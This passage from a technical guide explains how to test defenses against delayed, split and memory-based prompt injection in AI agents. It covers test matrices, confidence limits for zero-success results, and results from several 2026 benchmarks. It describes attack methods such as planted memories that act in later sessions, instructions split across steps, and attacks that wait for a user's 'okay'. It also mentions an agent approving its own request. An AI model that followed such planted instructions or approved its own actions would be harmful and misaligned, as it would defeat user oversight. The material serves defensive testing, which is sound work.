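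Each run needs a fresh copy of the account. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts every case with one, then deletes the conversation between sessions but keeps the stored files and memory. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also removes the planted item before the second session. Otherwise the assistant could read it again, and the test would measure a same-turn attack.

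To measure false refusals, the tester needs separate runs with no planted text, in which the user wants the marker action. The user could request it directly, answer a matching question with "yes", or answer one with "okay". Testing these three cases at the same four delays, counted from when the assistant last read outside content, adds 12 conditions and 1,200 runs.

| What to record | How to count it |
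|---|---|
| Attack success | The marker action ran, or the counter passed its limit |
| False refusals | The check blocked a marker action that the user wanted |
| Prompts per task | Approval requests shown, divided by the number of tasks |
| Tasks completed | Ordinary code finds the user's own task finished in the account |
| Stopping point | The first layer that stopped the attempt, or the stage at which it ended without any layer acting |

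The stopping point matters because one layer can keep another from being tested. If a content filter removes all the planted items, the 3,600 runs provide no evidence about the reply check behind it. The tester should then repeat the runs with the filter recording its decisions but blocking nothing.

### What no successes in 100 runs means

Suppose none of the 100 attacks in one condition succeeds. If the true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

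(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Runs with no successes | Highest true rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,600 | 0.08% |

The last row applies to the average over the whole matrix, so it doesn't rule out a weak condition. If one condition had a true rate of 3% and the other 35 had a rate of zero, the average would also be about 0.08%. An attacker who found the weak condition would use only that one.

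Picking out the conditions that happened to do well is also a mistake. If all 36 had a true rate of 3%, the chance that at least one would show no successful attacks is about 83%. For all 36 limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, each has to rise from 3.0% to about 6.4%. A tester who wants a firm limit of 1% for a serious action should therefore do more runs on the conditions that worry them most.

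Repeating the same planted text adds less information than the formula implies. If a tester uses five texts 20 times each and every attack fails, that is strong evidence about those five texts. For other texts an attacker might write, the evidence is closer to that from five runs than from 100, and five failed attacks in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%.

Comparing checks takes even more runs. A tester needs about 430 runs per check to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 5% and 10%. The false refusal rate is uncertain too, since five refusals in 100 legitimate runs could mean a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

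All these limits hold only for the kinds of attack in the test. The formula assumes that future attacks resemble a random sample of the tested ones, but an attacker keeps only the attacks that work.

Delay makes this problem harder to notice. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted text in an assistant's first session and measured its effect on later ones. They then had a language model improve the text using feedback from practice runs. With a memory system called Mem0, the improved text's success rate in the session where the assistant read it fell from 21.0% to 9.7%, but the share of later tasks it affected rose from 7.9% to 21.0%. A tester who scored only the first session would have concluded that the attack had become weaker.

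### Attacks that the assistant never read

An attack can fail because the check stopped it, because the model ignored it, or because the assistant never opened the planted item. The overall rate combines all three:

attack success rate = P(read) × P(proposed, if read) × P(executed, if proposed)

The check determines only the last factor, the share of proposed actions that get through. Suppose the assistant reads the planted item in 60 of 100 runs and proposes the marker action in 12, and the check blocks all 12. The attack has succeeded in none of the 100 runs, so the upper limit on its success rate is 3.0%. The check has been tried only 12 times, so the upper limit on its failure rate is about 22%. With the same check, the assistant could become much less safe if the developer switched to a model that opened more items or followed more instructions.

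A tester can get more evidence about the check by having a scripted agent propose the marker action in every run, much as *Approve What, Exactly?* did with the attacker's calls. The ordinary test is still worth running because it measures the assistant that people will use.

An attack that passes through memory can fail at more points. Xie and colleagues record whether the agent stored the instruction, whether a later session loaded it, and whether the agent then acted on it. In their online shopping cases, GLM-5.1 stored 37.0% of the instructions but acted on every one it later loaded. Llama-3.1-8B stored 96.3% and acted on 39.6% of those it loaded. The attacks succeeded at similar rates overall, 34.6% against GLM and 28.4% against Llama, but the models needed different defenses. A check on memory writes would have far more to stop with Llama, whereas GLM's greater weakness was acting on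 every instruction it loaded.

### The May 2026 study of injection depth

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) separated attacks that the agent resisted from those it never encountered. The study used 20 invented scenarios, each designed to need three tool calls, and planted the attack text in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth call. It ran 460 trials with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 per condition. "Depth" here means the number of tool calls within one task, so the user never sends a second message.

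The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Tool call with the planted text | Succeeded | Read but not followed | Never read | Success rate among attacks that were read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% |

The attack's overall success rate fell from 60% at the first call to 20% at the second and 10% at the third. Much of this drop happened because the agent finished its task before it reached the planted text. The zeros at the fourth and fifth calls are little evidence of safety, since none of the tasks needed that many calls.

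No attack on Claude Haiku succeeded at any depth. However, in nine of the 20 trials with text planted at the first call, Haiku made no tool calls. In the other 11, it made at least one call and didn't follow the planted instruction. Rashidi warns against treating the zero success rate as a measure of security, because Haiku would encounter more attacks in a product that required it to use its tools.

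The study also varied the maximum number of steps the agent could take. With limits of three, five and seven, attacks at the first call succeeded 60%, 60% and 65% of the time. The rates at the second and third calls stayed at 20% and 10%. Cutting the step limit therefore gave these short tasks little or no protection, but the result may not hold for tasks that need ten calls.

GPT-4o-mini was more vulnerable at the first call than at the second (*p* = 0.023), but the samples are too small to support most finer conclusions. The 60% result has a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%, and each result of zero in 20 is compatible with a rate of up to 16% by the method Rashidi used. The apparent growth in resistance is based on only seven attacks that the agent read at the second call and seven at the third. The success rate ranged from 25% to 75% across styles of planted text, but no style's rate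 differed from the original's by a statistically significant amount.

Rashidi suggests cleaning at least the first tool result, which accounted for 12 of the 18 successes. Cleaning only that result would be inadequate, because an attacker could move the text to the second result, where three of the four file-reading scenarios were vulnerable. The study's method is the part most useful for testing a reply check, as the study contains no evidence about instructions that wait for the user to write again.

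Rashidi also found two bugs before analysing the data. One counted five failed attacks as successes, and the other kept the planted text from reaching the agent at some positions. A tester should therefore read a sample of complete logs before trusting the totals, especially when the totals are zero.

### Benchmarks for longer attacks

*Bad Memory* (2026) compares memory-based injection to a malicious script stored on a website, where it can affect later visits. Unlike AgentDojo, several 2026 benchmarks test attacks that persist across sessions or develop over many steps.

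Spreading an attack over several steps can make it much more effective. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single injected message with an attack that led the agent towards the attacker's goal through up to five injections. The success rate rose from 62.5% to 79.9% against GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 21.5% against GPT-5.1, but stayed at zero against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longer attack also adapted to the agent's behaviour, so splitting alone may not explain the increases. Sonnet resisted both of these attacks, but entries planted in its memory led it to carry out a harmful task in 38.8% of cases.

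An attack's success also depends on its goal. In Xie and colleagues' tests with five models, 41.9% of attacks made in the first session succeeded in the later one. The rate was 73.6% for attacks that planted false facts, 35.5% for those that changed the agent's actions, and 6.8% for those that changed its preferences. A tester who uses only marker actions will therefore miss false facts, such as the early meeting that changes the heating time, and should add some cases that plant them.

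*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the weakness of a reply check. One of its six attack types waits for an ordinary affirmative reply before writing to memory. The agent OpenClaw stored the planted entry in 67.9% of these cases, and 13.8% of the stored entries influenced a later session. For another agent, Hermes, the figures were 76.0% and 92.8%. Multiplying each pair gives overall rates of about 9% for OpenClaw and 70% for Hermes. Both agents ran the same model, but Hermes loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to search for an entry.

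A new-session test should also use an account with some history. Yang and colleagues ran sequences of up to 60 sessions, and text planted in the memory system Letta still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. When they first filled the memory with around 50 harmless sessions, the planted text affected none. Another system, Memora, remained vulnerable under the same conditions. The planted text affected only 5.3% of its later tasks, but 45.2% of the sequences contained at least one affected task. The second figure is closer to the experience of someone who keeps the same assistant for months.

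For splitting, *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares a single harmful memory, several harmless-looking memories that do harm together, and a memory that stays dormant until a particular task comes up. With no defence, planted memories changed the answer in 54.7% to 66.9% of cases, depending on the model. Checking each memory before it was saved worked fairly well against single harmful memories, but much less well against the other two kinds.

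Gao and colleagues also offer a way to confirm that separate parts caused the harm together. The tester reruns the task without part A, without part B, and without both, then calculates

interaction = effect of removing A + effect of removing B − effect of removing both

A tester can remove each part alone, then both together, and score each removal 1 if the outcome changes and 0 if it doesn't. The tester then adds the two scores for single removals and subtracts the score for removing both. A split instruction gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, because removing either part stops it. Two complete copies of an instruction give 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, because either copy works alone. Without this calculation, a tester could easily mistake duplicates for a split instruction.

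The table shows which parts of the matrix the benchmarks cover.

| Benchmark | Size | Delay | Splitting | User's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLAB, by Jiang and colleagues | 644 cases, some with a malicious user | Later steps, and later use of memory | Over several steps | Not varied |
| XSPI-Bench, by Xie and colleagues | 486 cases | New session | Not varied | Not varied |
| MPBench, by Dash and colleagues | 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless cases | New session | Not varied | One attack type waits for agreement |
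| MemPoison, by Gao and colleagues | 1,227 cases | Later turn | Over several memories | Not varied |
| MemoryDojo, by Yang and colleagues | 155 sequences | Up to 60 sessions | Not varied | Not varied |
| MemHarmBench, by Wang and colleagues | 288 cases | New session | Not varied | Not varied |

None of these benchmarks combines delay, splitting and different user replies, and none measures how many approval prompts a user would see. They are good sources of test cases, but their scores can't replace tests of the 36 conditions.

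### Warning signs in use

A successful attack may leave the assistant's work looking normal. In MemHarmBench, once an agent had stored a planted rule, it followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no visible anomaly in 55.7% of cases on average. Operators therefore need to examine the order and timing of logged events as well as look for strange behaviour.

A sensitive action that follows a vague reply, such as "okay" or "thanks", is a warning sign. The log should include the assistant's previous message, because "okay" may be reasonable consent to a direct question, such as one about the heating. If sensitive actions often follow "thanks", the check is probably too lenient or isn't running.

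Approvals given within a second or two are also suspicious, because most decisions in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took far longer, even with a short description. Someone who has just asked for the heating may recognise the card and approve it faster, so there is no universal cut-off. An operator can compare each approval time with the length of the card and the user's usual speed. If the time is too short for a person to react, the agent may have approved its own request.

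The third sign is a memory entry written soon after the assistant read outside content, particularly if the user hadn't asked it to remember anything. "Soon" should include the rest of the session, because some assistants save a summary only when the session ends or the context fills up. Dash and colleagues recommend checking new entries against what the agent may store, which actions it may take and which addresses it may contact. This can catch a harmful entry before a later session uses it, even if its wording doesn't match a known attack.

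Most alerts will still be false. If one sensitive action in 10,000 is hostile and a warning sign appears on 1% of legitimate actions, there will be about 100 false alerts for each real one. These signs are better for choosing cases to review than for blocking actions automatically. When a reviewer confirms an attack, the developer can add a test to the matrix that reproduces the attack's delay, splitting and type of reply with a harmless marker action.
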